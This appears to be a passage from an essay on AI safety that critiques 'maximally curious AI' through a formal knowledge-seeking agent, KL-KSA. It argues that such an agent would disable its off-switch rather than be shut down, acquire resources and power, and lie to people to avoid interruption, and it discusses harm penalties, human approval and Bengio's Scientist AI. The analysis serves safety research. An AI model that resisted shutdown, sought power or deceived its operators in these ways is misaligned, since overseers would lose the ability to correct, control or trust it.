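A permanent shutdown ends the agent's learning, so KL-KSA avoids it like any other trap it already understands. Suppose it learns 0.1 bits per step, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, and its operators will switch it off after this step unless it spends the step disabling the switch. Allowing the shutdown is worth 0.1 bits, while disabling the switch is worth a discounted total of 9.9 bits, because the agent loses one step of learning and then continues.

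The agent would make the same choice if it were learning a thousand times more slowly, since both numbers would shrink by the same factor. It becomes indifferent only when nothing is left to learn. It has much less reason to avoid a temporary pause, because it loses only what it would have learned during the pause, and perhaps not even that if the world produces interesting records in the meantime.

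Resources matter to the agent for a similar reason, since telescopes, laboratories and money would let it answer questions it otherwise couldn't. Agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* criticizes Musk for never explaining how his proposal would overcome this pattern.

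Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi (2025) make a related argument in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence what it later observes. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that both curiosity and the pursuit of reward lead Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that predicts its own actions, to seek power.

The result does not apply directly to KL-KSA, because empowerment and information gain can differ. A switch that reliably turns a light on or off gives the agent 1 bit of empowerment at every step, but once the agent knows how the switch works, it learns nothing by using it. Control is useful to KL-KSA only where it leads to something the agent does not know, though this may be true of control over nearly everything while much remains unknown.

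Seeking truth does not make an agent honest, either. KL-KSA's utility depends on how accurate its own beliefs become, not on what it tells other people, so it lies if a lie makes people reveal more or keeps them from interrupting an experiment. Psychologists sometimes deceive their subjects for similar reasons. Musk tends to treat truth-seeking and honesty together. He often cites HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which was ordered to take the astronauts to a monolith but hide its nature from them, and so decided to deliver them dead. He concludes that nobody should force an AI to lie, but KL-KSA can have reason to lie without being forced.

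Patel objected that an AI could get its physics right and still mislead people about what it had done, and that good scientists have served terrible governments. Musk replied that reality is the best verifier, since a badly designed rocket explodes. But that test does not detect an AI that understands the rocket perfectly and gives people a false account of it.

### Whether an AI would have this kind of curiosity

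Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give a real AI a particular goal. KL-KSA has its goal by definition, but developers of real AIs reward behaviour that looks curious and punish behaviour that does not. Many different goals produce the same behaviour in training. An AI might explore Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune because it wants to learn, or because it wants complete knowledge of every existing object. An AI with the second goal might forbid people to have children, because each new person would add to what it has to know.

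KL-KSA's definition of curiosity avoids this particular mistake, but that doesn't help a developer who cannot tell which kind of curiosity training has produced.

Alexander thinks Musk's plan makes the problem worse in two ways. People use today's AI for office work, so developers can test whether it follows orders, but they would get much less practice with a goal of maximal curiosity. An AI that follows orders can also help with safety research, whereas a curious one might prefer to study something else, such as insects. Alexander sees little evidence for Musk's fear that a moral AI could flip into its opposite. If Musk were right, a curious AI could flip too, and might come to prefer boring things such as moon dust to interesting ones such as cities.

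Another difficulty is that human curiosity is selective. Most people would rather hear why their neighbours are getting divorced than learn the melting point of tungsten. An AI with the same tastes might find people fascinating, but its designers would have to specify which truths people care about, and people disagree about that. This is close to the problem of specifying human values, which Musk hoped to avoid. Designers can build an agent that maximises information gain without specifying these tastes, but for the same reason the agent would give people no special importance.

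Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against the hopeful idea that any sufficiently intelligent AI would become curious in a human way. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence, they accept that every capable mind must investigate things. People do so partly because discovery feels good, but another mind could instead calculate how useful a piece of information is likely to be, a quantity decision theorists call the value of information.

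For example, suppose a prize of 100 points is equally likely to be at the end of either of two roads. A map that shows which road to take is worth 50 points, because it raises the expected prize from 50 to 100. Now suppose both roads lead to 100 points, and the map shows only whether a distant gate is red or green. This map would still give KL-KSA 1 bit of information, but it is worth 0 points to an agent that wants points.

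Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely use this calculation in place of curiosity, and that an AI that began with a curious drive might replace the drive with the calculation. They imagine an AI that wants tasty cheesecake. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every kind, then makes the best one over and over until the end of time. It explores thoroughly but never values variety for its own sake.

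The theory of universal agents partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. AIXI already explores by this kind of calculation, but it can stop exploring too early, so the calculation does not fully replace a built-in drive to explore. Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that an AI judges changes to its goals by what it wants now. KL-KSA, whose only goal is information gain, would expect to learn less after such a change, so it would have no reason to make one. Their argument therefore has little force against a KL-KSA that somebody had managed to build. It does remove the hope that an AI built for some other purpose would come to love discovery, and people along with it.

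### Curiosity alongside other values

A defender of Musk can say that he never meant curiosity to be an AI's only value. He added truth and beauty in the interview with Kamath, and told The Economist that an AI should care about humanity and want people to be happy. He also told Patel that he would instruct Grok, xAI's model, to remember to "expand human consciousness".

Giving a curious agent a second value can make it much safer, because the total amount it can learn is limited. Suppose the agent's utility is its information gain minus a penalty of 0.1 bits for each harmful experiment, and its prior has 10 bits of entropy. Without discounting, it can expect to gain at most 10 bits over its whole life. A plan that does no harm has an expected utility of at least 0, and the best plan must do at least as well. The best plan therefore includes at most 100 harmful experiments on average, since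 the expected penalty for more would exceed 10 bits. A penalty of 1 bit per harmful experiment lowers the limit to 10.

These limits are only averages under the mixture, and the uncertainty about a world full of people would be far more than 10 bits. With a billion bits of uncertainty and a penalty of 0.1 bits per harmful experiment, the limit is ten billion harmful experiments, more than one for each person alive. The penalty also works only if the agent recognizes harm, and specifying harm well enough for that would be most of the work that Musk wanted curiosity to make unnecessary.

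Designers could instead forbid some experiments outright, or let people approve them. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agents partly do this, since they are unlikely to be the first to cause an event that their mentor has avoided. Alexander prefers an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be as curious as possible and then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. Musk's plan was meant to keep any one person from dictating an AI's values, but it gives up this option. Alexander replies that choosing curiosity is also a choice of values, and one that nobody can later reverse.

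In December 2026, Musk praised the goal of maximizing human freedom, which, according to Huxiu, he described as letting people do what they want as long as they do not harm others. This goal would rule out cages and dissection much more directly than curiosity does, but an AI pursuing it would still need to measure freedom and weigh one person's against another's.

### Explaining the world without acting on it

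In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part of the system produces theories that account for the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. They suggest using it to speed up research and to check whether the actions of other AI systems are dangerous.

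Both Scientist AI and KL-KSA weigh competing explanations of what they observe, but KL-KSA also has a policy for obtaining more data, and all the dangers above come from that policy. A system that only explains has no reason to lock people away, disable a switch or take over a power station, as long as its developers succeed in building it without goals.

This limits what the system can learn. If it had only records of solitary and ill people who live as they like, it could never tell whether isolation causes illness. The weights it gives the competing hypotheses would stay equal however many records it had. It could report that an experiment would settle the matter and estimate how much the result would reveal, and people would then decide whether to run the experiment. But the arrangement would fail if developers rewarded the system for recommending whatever taught it the most, because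 it would then be a knowledge-seeking agent that acted through the people who followed its advice.
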